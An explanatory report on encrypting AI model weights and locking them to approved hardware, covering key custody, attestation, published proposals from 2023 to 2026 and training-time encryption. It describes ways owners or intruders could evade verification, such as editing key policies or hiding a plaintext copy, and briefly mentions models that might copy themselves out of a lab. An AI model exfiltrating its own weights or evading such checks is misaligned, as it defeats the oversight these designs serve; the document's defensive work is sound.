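# Hardware-locked AI model weights and the custody of their keys

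## What encrypted weights, keys and attestation are

Hardware-locked AI model weights are a model's learned numbers, encrypted so that only approved chips can decrypt and run them. A developer might lock weights this way to prevent theft. A regulator or treaty body might want the lock because, if the weights are useless without a key, inspectors could track who can run a model by monitoring the keys instead of the files.

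### Weights and their size

A large language model produces text through a long series of matrix multiplications. The computer converts the user's text into a list of numbers and multiplies it by one table of numbers after another, and the final result determines the next word. The numbers in these tables are the weights, which training gradually adjusts until the model performs well. RAND, an American research institute, singled out the weights in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* because they are the product of all the data, algorithmic improvements and computing that went into the model. The study cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

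A thief who takes the weights pays none of this. A copied file holds the same numbers in the same order, so it gives the thief the same model, and the owner still has the original. According to RAND, the thief also needs chips to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the tables fit together. RAND estimates that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and says the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The copied file does not include the developer's usage rules and monitoring. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, adds that a thief can remove the model's safety measures and retrain it for harmful purposes.

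A model with one trillion weights, or parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model with published weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave its download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. A 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, so the one-terabyte file is some 31 billion times as large as its key. Sending that file out of a building over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, while the key can be written on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters.

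RAND says the large size of the weights helps the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. It says the architecture is harder to protect because it is much smaller, and an engineer can memorise it. A random key is hard to memorise but smaller still, so guarding keys instead of files gives up the defender's advantage of size.

### Why encryption stops when computation starts

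A cipher such as AES, the most widely used standard, combines readable data (plaintext) with a key to produce ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try them all.

Data may need this protection at rest on a disk, in transit on a network, and in use by a processor. Cloud computing typically covers the first two and decrypts the data for processing, according to Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft report from the US standards institute NIST. The data is decrypted because a good cipher destroys the numerical relations on which the computation depends. Suppose a weight is 3 and the input is 5, so that the model needs the product 15. A cipher might turn the 3 into 8,141. Multiplying that by 5 gives 40,705, and decrypting the result gives nothing related to 15. *Confidential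 Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, therefore starts from the premise that running a model requires full access to its weights, inputs and outputs.

During that time the plaintext weights are in the machine's working memory. According to Jang, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that lets several virtual machines share one server) and the cloud provider's administrative tools can normally read them there, so any employee or intruder who controls one of these can too.

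Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on ciphertext, is still too slow for large models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 25.3 seconds on eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators just to read in a 128-token prompt, with a model of only 8 billion parameters. Such systems also tend not to protect the weights. Themis, which Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built for the same model, keeps the user's prompt encrypted, but the server holds the weights in plaintext.

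### Two layers of keys

Suppose a lab has trained a one-trillion-parameter model and wants to run it in a data centre that another company operates. A regulator wants to know that nobody can run the model anywhere else. The lab prepares the weights in four steps.

1. It generates a random 256-bit number, the data key *D*.
2. It encrypts the weights *W* with the data key: *C* = Enc(*D*, *W*). The ciphertext *C* is about as large as the weights, a terabyte.
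3. It encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key *K*: *B* = Enc(*K*, *D*). The wrapped key *B* is tiny.
4. It erases the readable copy of *D* and puts *C* and *B* into the data centre's ordinary storage.

To run the model, someone who can use *K* must unwrap *B* to get *D*, then decrypt *C* with *D*. Engineers call this envelope encryption. Its main advantage is that the lab can move control of the model to a new wrapping key by re-encrypting 32 bytes instead of a terabyte. An important limit for custody is that anyone who copied *D* before the change can still decrypt every old copy of *C*, whatever the lab later does to the wrapping key.

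The wrapping key can also belong to a single chip. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for small devices outside data centres, the developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key and then encrypts that key with the chip's public key. Anyone can encrypt data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The chip stores its private key in fuses that software cannot read.

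In the running example, the lab keeps its wrapping key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that creates, stores and uses keys. An HSM can unwrap a data key on request without ever releasing the wrapping key in readable form; a key restricted in this way is called non-exportable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that with a well-built key management system, control of the weights depends on whom the system's policy authorises to use the key, rather than on who knows it. They also describe an attack in which an intruder takes over the lab's administrator account with its cloud provider, edits the policy to grant himself decryption rights, and decrypts the weights without ever seeing the wrapping key. Any list of who can use a key therefore has to include everyone who can change the policy.

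### Trusted hardware and attestation

The weights still have to be decrypted somewhere. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data from everything outside it, including, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the owner of the hardware. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual mechanism: the manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, which uses them to encrypt data before it leaves the processor for memory. For AI, the protection has to cover the accelerator, the chip that does most of the computation, because a TEE on the main processor doesn't protect weights that are exposed in the accelerator's memory. Jang dates the first graphics processor with this feature, the H100, to July 2023, and notes that access controls, not encryption, protect the H100's own memory.

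The lab cannot see into the data centre, so it needs evidence that a distant machine is such a chip and is running the lab's software. In attestation, the chip provides this evidence by signing a statement of its identity and the software it has loaded, using a secret attestation key that the manufacturer vouches for. Anyone who extracts that key can impersonate the chip.

The statement identifies the software by its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a guide to running models this way, says that changes to the operating system's kernel, the drivers, the inference server or the relevant settings all change the measurement. Under its procedure, operators approve each new value before keys become available again. A measurement establishes which program is running, but not that the program is harmless.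 If the lab's own software contained a hidden function that wrote the weights to a disk, the chip would still correctly attest to that software. That is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the source code and recommend reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that it gets the same program. The regulator would need to do this as much as the lab.

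The key broker is the service that checks attestations and decides whether to release a data key. When the data centre switches on an accelerator, the broker compares the measurement with the value on its approved list. If the two match, the broker arranges for the data key to be unwrapped and sends it to the accelerator in a form that only that TEE can open (the full exchange has more steps and more places to fail). In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's provider defines the release policy and a key-management authority carries it out. The technology does not determine who that authority should be. If the lab runs the broker, the regulator relies on the lab's own records of which machines received the key.

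### Counting keys instead of files

Guarding weights has so far mostly meant file custody, which shows who holds the weights by accounting for every copy of the file. The proposal is to replace this with key custody, which shows who can use the weights by accounting for the keys that decrypt them. Encrypted copies could then sit on any number of disks, because weights may be copyable and still useless without authorised hardware, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) puts it.

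*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists two approaches among the ways to find out where a model is running. Under the first, very strong security keeps the weights in the data centre where they were trained, and someone must monitor that security continuously. Under the second, the developer encrypts the weights to the public keys of chosen chips, so only those chips can decrypt and run the model. Inspectors then have to locate the chips, which Scher and Thiergart consider much easier than finding every place where an unrestricted model might run.

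In the running example, the regulator's ledger would be short, listing one wrapping key in one HSM, the people who can change the broker's policy, and the accelerators that have received the data key. The regulator could conclude from it that nobody else can run the model only if three further things are true: no plaintext copy of the weights exists outside the TEEs, no unrecorded copy of either key exists, and no machine on the list has leaked the key or the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the first condition as outside the scope of their design and warn that insecure backups could defeat the confidentiality of the weights. The third is demanding because a single leak would break it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies a proposed sealed accelerator with a second processor to enforce agreed rules (a FlexHEG), notes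 that one compromised device may be enough to get a powerful model out of the protected hardware. The ledger would still list the keys correctly after such a leak, but it would no longer show everyone who could run the model.

### The thief and the deceiving owner

Whether those three conditions hold depends heavily on whether the lab wants to keep its weights secret. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for an encrypted model file format, describes the simplest case of theft, in which the attacker can copy the whole encrypted file and examine it with any tool, and lacks only the keys. It assumes a trustworthy key broker and leaves the broker's protection to others. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow for a stronger attacker, who controls every machine and network outside the TEE. In both cases the lab wants its weights to stay secret, so it has every reason to erase stray plaintext, encrypt its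 backups and guard the HSM. If it does these things well and the TEE holds, the thief gets only a terabyte of unreadable data.

The other opponent is an owner who deceives an inspector. In research on verification, the monitored operator is called the prover and the inspecting party the verifier. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes a prover who controls the machines and may want to run undeclared computation. Such an owner doesn't need to break the encryption. If the lab finished training outside a TEE, it had the weights in plaintext before encrypting them and can keep a copy. It can also write down the data key in step 1 and skip the erasure in step 4, which leaves it only 32 bytes to hide. Afterwards, the lab can run the model on machines unknown to the regulator, even though every attestation the regulator receives is genuine and every measurement matches the approved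 list.

Cryptographic evidence works well for confirming what someone presents but poorly for revealing omissions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the related point that signed records of computation must be comprehensive as well as authentic, because a prover might delete a record or never create it. Even complete records from the declared chips would leave out an undeclared computing cluster.

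An owner of the hardware is more dangerous than a thief, who may get only a few minutes with a machine, because the owner can take one apart in a laboratory over several months. Scher and Thiergart, who write with rival states in mind, doubt that locking weights to particular chips would, without substantial hardening, protect against physical extraction of the chips' private keys. They also warn that confining weights to a data centre works only if its security holds against insiders from the country that operates it.

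The same design can therefore protect the weights from thieves without constraining the lab that owns them. Suppose a lab encrypts its weights, protects its HSM and releases keys only to attested accelerators, but keeps one plaintext copy on a disk in a safe. Theft from the data centre is now much harder, but a regulator still cannot rule out a second, secret deployment. To constrain the lab as well, a design would have to deny it access to the plaintext weights from the start of training and prevent it from having sole control of the keys.

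## Proposals to tie model weights to hardware, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and September 2026, AI developers, research institutes and security companies published eight notable proposals for tying weights to hardware. All combine encryption with some kind of trusted hardware, but they differ in whom the lock should stop, which anyone building a regime has to decide first. Seven protect the model's owner against thieves, cloud providers or customers. The eighth is flexHEG, the sealed accelerator mentioned earlier, whose designers mainly wanted to hold owners to international agreements.

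### Leasing a model to an untrusted borrower

The earliest proposal came in 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and Mithril Security, a start-up. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* describes a custodian leasing a powerful model to a borrower that wants to run it on its own servers. Because the custodian doesn't trust the borrower with the weights, it asks for three guarantees: that the borrower cannot read the weights, that the custodian gets reliable figures on how much computing the borrower does, and that the custodian has an off-switch the borrower cannot remove.

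The two organisations built a demonstration that packages a model inside SGX, a trusted execution environment on Intel's processors, and released the code for anyone to use. They said it might not be ready for deployment, because it ran on general-purpose processors, which are slow for AI, and because some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures.

They also imagined the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries without giving the models away. This is the closest the project came to an arrangement between states, but the lock would restrict only the ally. The American owner would control the off-switch and would presumably keep its own plaintext copy.

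### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* followed in May 2024, with thieves as the opponent. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND defined five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort.
- SL3: criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
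- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year.
- SL5: most of the few operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

Trusted hardware enters at SL4, where RAND recommends TEEs for protecting weights in use and sets three conditions:

1. The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
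2. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there.
3. The TEE must run only signed, audited code specified in advance. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs nothing except the model's response.

According to RAND, the TEEs in graphics processors did not meet the first condition in 2024 and were not yet ready for production. RAND included the measure anyway because its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

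The second condition matters because keys are small. At SL4, RAND also calls for hardware limits, such as low-bandwidth cables, on how much data can leave the protected area, and suggests a yearly total of about 5 percent of the weights' size. For the one-terabyte model in the running example, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 1,600 bytes a second. A thief would need twenty years to copy out the whole file, or ten for a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, but a 32-byte key would take a fiftieth of a second. If encrypted copies of the model are in ordinary storage elsewhere, the limit gives little protection unless the key stays inside the TEE.

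For SL5, RAND recommended developing a new kind of HSM that would hold the weights as well as their keys. It would run and fine-tune the model on request, and its hardware would prevent it from ever outputting the weights. Large models need many accelerators working together, and RAND left open how these devices would share weights during training. RAND also wanted lost keys to be unrecoverable at this level, even though losing a key would make the data permanently unreadable.

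These measures leave the lab in charge of its model. From SL3 upwards, RAND would allow full copies of the weights once several people, including a senior executive, have approved them. This protects well against a rogue employee, but managers who wanted a secret copy could approve one themselves. At SL5, RAND suggests running production models only on the special HSMs, but it accepts that initial training may have to happen outside them, on an isolated network.

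### OpenAI's call for trusted accelerators

OpenAI also addressed theft in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, a May 2024 post directed at the AI and security industries. The first of its six measures was trusted computing for accelerators. Each chip would have its own cryptographic identity, so a developer could encrypt weights for specific chips or groups of chips. The weights would stay encrypted until they reached the accelerator, and only chips belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them.

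OpenAI argued that a model has to be online to be useful. A rarely used cryptographic key can be stored on a disconnected machine in a guarded room, but a model that answers customers' requests needs its weights available all the time. The company wanted to protect the weights from intruders and from the cloud provider's own engineers and technicians. It did not specify who should decide which parties are authorised.

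In the post, OpenAI called for investment but acknowledged that TEEs on ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities, and said of the accelerator version that "its success is far from given". TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's hardware chief has since called for secure execution paths in accelerators and kill switches built into AI clusters.

### FlexHEG and the owner as opponent

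The flexHEG proposal appeared in August 2024, in a memo and a longer interim report. The memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argues that penalties after the fact may be useless if breaking a rule could cause a catastrophe, so states would need hardware that makes it technically impossible for any party to break the agreed rules. One possible rule is that weights must be encrypted so that only other flexHEG devices, or particular ones, can use them.

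The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing the accelerator, its memory and a second, general-purpose processor. This secure processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can inspect, block or encrypt whatever passes between them.

Suppose the lab in the running example trains its model entirely on flexHEG accelerators, and the rule on encrypted weights is in force. When the lab saves the weights to disk, the secure processors encrypt them first. The lab can copy the file freely, but to run the model it has to load the file into another flexHEG device, which decrypts it inside the enclosure. The lab never holds its weights in plaintext, so it has no readable copy to hide.

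The lab owns these machines and may try to open them, so the enclosure has to withstand attacks by a well-equipped owner. Petrie and colleagues want it to resist even attacks by states. If sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets and permanently disables the accelerator, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. The memo also suggests using nanothermite, an incendiary material, with a circuit that prevents ignition only while it has power, so cutting the electricity would set the nanothermite off.

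The rules would be in firmware, so states could change them without replacing the chips. A set number of parties would have to sign each change, and a chip that missed its updates would stop working. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be fully open source, partly so that owners can check it for hidden surveillance. The chips would never report to anyone without the owner's permission and review.

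FlexHEG is a different kind of custody from the regulator's ledger described earlier, in which inspectors record who has received a key and look for discrepancies. With flexHEG, the chips themselves enforce the rule, and the memo claims that this removes the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. That claim goes too far, because the memo itself makes these capabilities conditional on every high-performance AI accelerator having the mechanism, and somebody would have to confirm that. Somebody would also have to check that the factories had built the enclosures and secure processors honestly. The memo treats this as out of scope, while Petrie and colleagues suggest random inspections of the supply chain.

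In 2024 flexHEG was mostly a plan. The memo rated its components between 2 and 6 on the technology readiness scale (1 is a basic principle, 9 a system proven in use) and set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues reported work on a demonstrator that used off-the-shelf parts, at less than $5,000 a unit, and was not intended to meet all their security requirements. They were confident that some version of flexHEG was feasible but uncertain whether it could be secure enough without making the chips too expensive or too slow.

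A three-part series in 2025 developed the proposal with an overview, a study of the technical options, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which warns, as cited earlier, that one compromised device may be enough to release a model. This is a serious problem for a lock meant to restrain the hardware's owners, because each owner has many devices on which to practise breaking it.

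Scher and Thiergart's idea of encrypting weights to the public keys of chosen chips has a similar purpose. It relies less on the hardware and more on inspectors, who have to find the chips and track them.

### Theft protection in more detail

The next proposals again addressed the theft of weights. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a broad research agenda, discussed encrypted processing as a way to keep attackers from reading weights while a model runs. The fused keys described earlier would protect the company operating the model.

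Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a more detailed design in June 2025. Under it, the model's owner, the customer who supplies the data, and the company that runs the machines should not have to trust one another. The owner could then run its model in another company's data centre, or on a customer's premises, without revealing the weights.

They compare three places for the service that holds the keys:

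- In the owner's account with the cloud provider, it is convenient to set up but open to the policy-editing attack described earlier.
- On a machine of the owner's own, it avoids that attack. The owner then has to secure the machine and write software that checks attestations correctly, and both are difficult.
- Inside the TEE, the key never leaves the protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's second condition as effectively requiring this arrangement. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, however, so the service may have to keep the key in the memory of a machine that never switches off.

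Of these, the third arrangement protects best against thieves. It is less clearly useful to a regulator, who would need some way to take part in decisions made inside the lab's own TEE.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the number of components a regulator has to trust depends on the accelerator. In the simplest version, encrypted weights pass through the host computer and only the accelerator can decrypt them. In another, a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so plaintext exists in two places. A third version attaches an ordinary accelerator to the main processor's TEE and sends it the weights unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say is not fully secure.

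They briefly note that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights out of its own reach from the start of training, a possibility that matters a great deal to inspectors. The owner could train the model inside a TEE, or secure the training servers as well as it can and destroy the plaintext weights immediately after training. Both methods are outside the scope of their design. In both, the owner would be restricting itself by choice, and an outsider would still need evidence that it had done so.

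In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's highest security level into draft requirements. They wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose participants include security engineers from leading AI labs. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and state support. Their main case is a lab close to automating AI research, whose models would be especially attractive to foreign governments. They also consider models that might try to copy themselves out of the lab, but the draft has no measures specifically for that.

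Under the draft, a lab would keep its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single facility and run only approved, signed code. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt it. The accelerator would then encrypt its results before the host computer could reach them.

Current commercial chips fall short of this, according to Thiergart and colleagues. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a TEE in the main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, and chipmakers don't promise to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also extract data by combining operations that are each authorised individually. Labs could address this without the chipmakers' help by allowing only larger blocks of code that someone has checked for such leaks. Other improvements have to come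 from the chipmakers and take years, so the draft urges labs to approach them while they are still designing new chips. The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029.

The draft, version 0.1, would make theft much harder if labs adopted it. It would be of little use to an outside inspector, because a lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the lab's facilities.

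### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the kind of lease the Future of Life Institute had described three years earlier. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, attributes the demand for it to customers who insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control, including "sovereign clouds" within their own country's borders. Once the weights have left the developer's data centre, the developer has a contract but no technical way to enforce it. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said the manifest "protects the model from the customer".

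*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Siddique, Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes a manifest that identifies the encrypted weights and sets the conditions for releasing their key, such as which serving software and hardware evidence are acceptable. The model's builder and a custodian both sign the manifest, and the custodian runs the key-release service. Permission lapses unless the customer's system renews it.

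The separate custodian makes this format more useful to a regulator than most of the earlier designs. A regulator or treaty body could in principle be the custodian and refuse to sign a policy or release a key. But it would control only the copies that the builder had chosen to encrypt in this format, and the builder could still run the original unencrypted weights anywhere.

OPAQUE describes the standard as a developer preview, and the specification has not reached version 1.0. The company says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors, but the public demonstration uses simulated hardware evidence and a placeholder key. Pogorelec adds that a valid signature does not rule out the possibility that an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the chip.

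Companies already sell services that use the same kind of hardware to protect customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes how Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to an existing product so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see it. Such services give chipmakers a reason to improve TEEs, whatever happens to the market for locked weights.

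### Keys trained into the model

Other researchers build the lock into the model's behaviour. In one approach, developers train a network on inputs scrambled with a secret key, so that it gives accurate answers only when the user scrambles new inputs in the same way. In *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) pursue the related goal of letting anyone download and run a model while its owner controls its use and can charge for it.

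A trained-in lock leaves the model's weights as ordinary readable numbers. Without the key, the model runs but performs badly, and someone with enough data and computing power can try to retrain it until it works normally. Encrypted weights cannot be retrained without the key. A trained-in lock has the advantage of needing no special hardware. But because retraining might remove the lock, an inspector who knew where every key was could not conclude that nobody else was able to use the model, and key custody depends on that conclusion.

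### Why so few designs bind the owner

Incentives explain much of the imbalance. A lab loses money and a competitive lead when someone steals its model, and it can install protection without asking anyone. It has much less reason to buy a lock that limits its own use of the model, especially if its rivals don't have to buy one. Petrie and colleagues expect their research to be useful for commercial security too, and describe flexHEG as an improved and extended form of the confidential computing that companies already use. Commercial buyers may well want a stronger enclosure, encryption and attestation, but they have no obvious reason to want other parties to have a say over the rules, and only governments are likely to require it.

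| Proposal | What it locks | Against whom | Who controls the keys | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, November 2023 | A leased model | The borrower | The custodian, who also has an off-switch | Demonstration on Intel processors |
| RAND, SL4, May 2024 | Weights in use | Leading state-backed hackers | A TEE under the lab's control | Recommendation that accelerators did not yet meet |
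| OpenAI, May 2024 | Weights until they reach the accelerator | Intruders and cloud staff | Not specified | Call for investment |
| FlexHEG (Petrie and colleagues), 2024 to 2025 | Weights leaving a flexHEG device | The owner, including a state | Secure processors, under rules signed by several parties | Design, with a partial prototype under way in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | Weights while a model runs | Thieves | The chip, using keys fused in by its manufacturer | Part of a research agenda |
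| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, June 2025 | Weights while a model runs | Cloud providers, customers and intruders | The owner, or a key service inside the TEE | Reference design |
| SL5 Task Force (Thiergart and colleagues), March 2026 | A lab's most sensitive models | Top-priority state operations | The lab | Draft standard, version 0.1 |
| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, September 2026 | Copies sent to customers | The customer | A custodian, under a policy signed with the builder | Developer preview |

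## Encrypting weights during training

Most of these proposals protect a finished model. By then its weights have usually existed in plaintext for weeks or months, on many chips and in many saved copies. A thief can target any of those copies, and a lab can secretly keep one. An inspector can therefore learn more from the encryption the earlier it starts.

### Where the plaintext is

A model's weights are random numbers when training begins, and are worthless at that point. In each training step, the accelerators run a batch of data through the model and measure the error (the forward pass), calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error (the backward pass, which produces numbers called gradients), and adjust the weights. The weights gain value gradually over many steps, so a copy taken shortly before the end may be nearly as capable as the final model.

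The accelerators need plaintext for all of this. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so labs divide it among many. *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for saving large models, describes a common method in which each chip holds a share of the weights and collects the other shares of a layer just before computing it. Unless the links between the chips are encrypted, plaintext weights cross them at every step.

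The chips also hold the optimizer state, the numbers that the training software uses to calculate how much to change each weight. *TierCheck* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes, puts the weights at 2 bytes per parameter and a full training snapshot at 14. For the one-trillion-parameter model in the running example, that is 2 terabytes of weights and 14 terabytes in all. The other 12 bytes typically hold two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight, so a lab that encrypted the weights but not the optimizer state would leave the more precise copy of the model unprotected.

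### One checkpoint's route to storage

A checkpoint is a snapshot that lets the lab resume training after a crash. Labs typically save one every few hundred steps, according to *BitSnap* (2025), a checkpoint compression system. Without a lock, a checkpoint is exposed at each stage of its route:

1. **Accelerator memory.** Each chip holds its share of the weights and optimizer state in plaintext, and anyone who controls the server's software may be able to read it.
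2. **The link to the server.** The chip copies its share to the server's main memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, note that engineers commonly use devices that record everything crossing this link.
3. **Server memory.** Software gathers the data and converts it into files, a process that *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes as staging and serialising. Some systems, including BitSnap, also keep a copy in memory for quick recovery.
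4. **Storage.** Each chip's optimizer state goes into a separate file, but labs usually save the weights as one consolidated file so that they can run the model at any time. That file is the most convenient one to steal.
5. **Evaluation copies.** Testers need a version they can run. In the experiments for *LayerCheck* (2026), another checkpointing system, every checkpoint included an additional 16-bit copy of the weights for this purpose.
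6. **Research tools.** Researchers who fine-tune the model or study its internal workings load the weights into their own programs, often on other machines.

A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500 would produce 200 snapshots, or 2.8 petabytes for the example model. The lab would probably delete most of them. An inspector who arrived later would have only the lab's records as evidence that it had deleted the missing snapshots without moving any elsewhere first.

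### Three times to start encrypting

Encrypting the model only at release takes the least computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that one processor core can encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes a second, so the one-terabyte release version would take little more than a minute. This protects the copies that the lab sends out but leaves all six stages exposed. It also gives an inspector no evidence about earlier copies, because the encrypted file is the same whether or not the lab kept a plaintext copy.

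Encrypting every checkpoint takes more time, but still not much. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight chips. At 14 bytes per parameter, each chip would have about 72 gigabytes to save, which would take between 7 and 20 seconds at the encrypted transfer speeds they measured. With a checkpoint every 500 steps, that delay would occur about once every two hours. The encryption protects the files in storage and any evaluation copies made from them, as long as testers decrypt the copies only in protected hardware. Plaintext remains in the accelerators and, if the server does the encrypting outside a TEE, in the server's memory.

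The inspector would get a list of encrypted checkpoints and a record of the keys used for them. These cover only the checkpoints the lab declared, and the same server could also have written an unencrypted copy of the weights. A more detailed training record would not reveal that copy. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes an append-only cryptographic log that would let outsiders check which data went into a model and whether anyone made undeclared updates. Copying the weights is not an update, so the log would not record it.

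The third option is to train inside TEEs from the first step. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes an early design for the AI chips of Graphcore, a British company. The parties describe the job in a manifest, which the device's attestation covers. The attestation report also lists who may receive the finished model. After training, the device encrypts the weights with a key derived from random values supplied by all the parties, and it releases that key only to the listed receivers. If the only receiver were an HSM that the lab could not control alone, the lab would never get the weights in plaintext. If a regulator supplied one of the random values, the lab presumably also could not work out the key by itself.

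This option yields by far the best evidence, because signed statements from the hardware would cover the whole period in which someone could have made a plaintext copy. As with any attestation, the strength of the evidence depends on what the approved program allows. The statements support the conclusion that no plaintext copy got out if the training program can write only ciphertext, but not if researchers can run any command, since one of those commands could save the weights unencrypted.

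The attested run also has to start from random weights or from weights that were already locked. Otherwise a lab could do most of the training outside TEEs, keep a copy of the model, and run only the last few steps inside them. The lab could still repeat the whole run with the same code and data on undeclared machines, but that would cost about as much as the first run.

A lab cannot produce this evidence later for models trained before the regime began. Copying a file doesn't change the original, so no test of the weights can reveal whether a copy exists. An attestation made today covers only what a chip is running today. The lab could continue training an old model inside TEEs, which would give the new version a clean record from that point on. Copies of the old version might still exist, and they would matter less only as newer models surpassed it.

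### What Nvidia's chips support

Training inside TEEs is much harder on large clusters than on one chip, because the chips constantly exchange weights, gradients and intermediate results. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can fully protect a single chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that its eight-chip mode encrypts traffic to the main processor but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between the chips. Nvidia says it removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance. According to Jang, Hopper chips do not support confidential computing for large-scale training.

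Encrypting those links can slow training a great deal. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied a common arrangement in which every chip holds the whole model, works on different data and then combines its gradients with the others'. The chips pass pieces of the gradients around a ring. Each chip decrypts the piece it receives, adds its own numbers, encrypts the result and sends it on. With *n* chips this takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds, so four chips need 6 and eight need 14. The software also splits the gradients into many small messages so that it can send some while still calculating others, and each message must be encrypted and checked separately, which adds more time.

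On four chips, training steps took an average of 8.68 times as long with TEEs as without them. GPT-2-XL, a small language model by current standards, slowed the most, taking 41.6 times as long. Sending fewer, larger messages shortened the steps considerably, but GPT-2-XL still took about three times as long as without TEEs.

The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight chips, and the cost there is far lower. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, ran the same training jobs with and without protection on eight B200 chips:

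| Model | Number format | Step without protection | Step with protection | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters | 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters | 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | Not specified | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. In all three cases, encrypted traffic between the chips caused the entire delay, and the calculations ran at full speed. Better chips may not explain the whole improvement on Lee and colleagues' results, because the two teams used different models and divided the work differently. If chip time for a training run cost $200 million, an extra 10 to 13 percent would add $20 million to $26 million, which a lab guarding a valuable model might accept.

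Larger runs use many servers, so they would probably slow down more than Asad and Grunseid's test, which used only one. With protection on, a network card can no longer read an accelerator's memory directly, so data has to pass through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid found that transfers over this path were 15 to 19 times slower than normal. They expect TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices securely, to remove this detour once accelerators, network cards and processors all support it, but their own system did not yet support it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise warns of substantial overheads, particularly for training that moves a lot of data.

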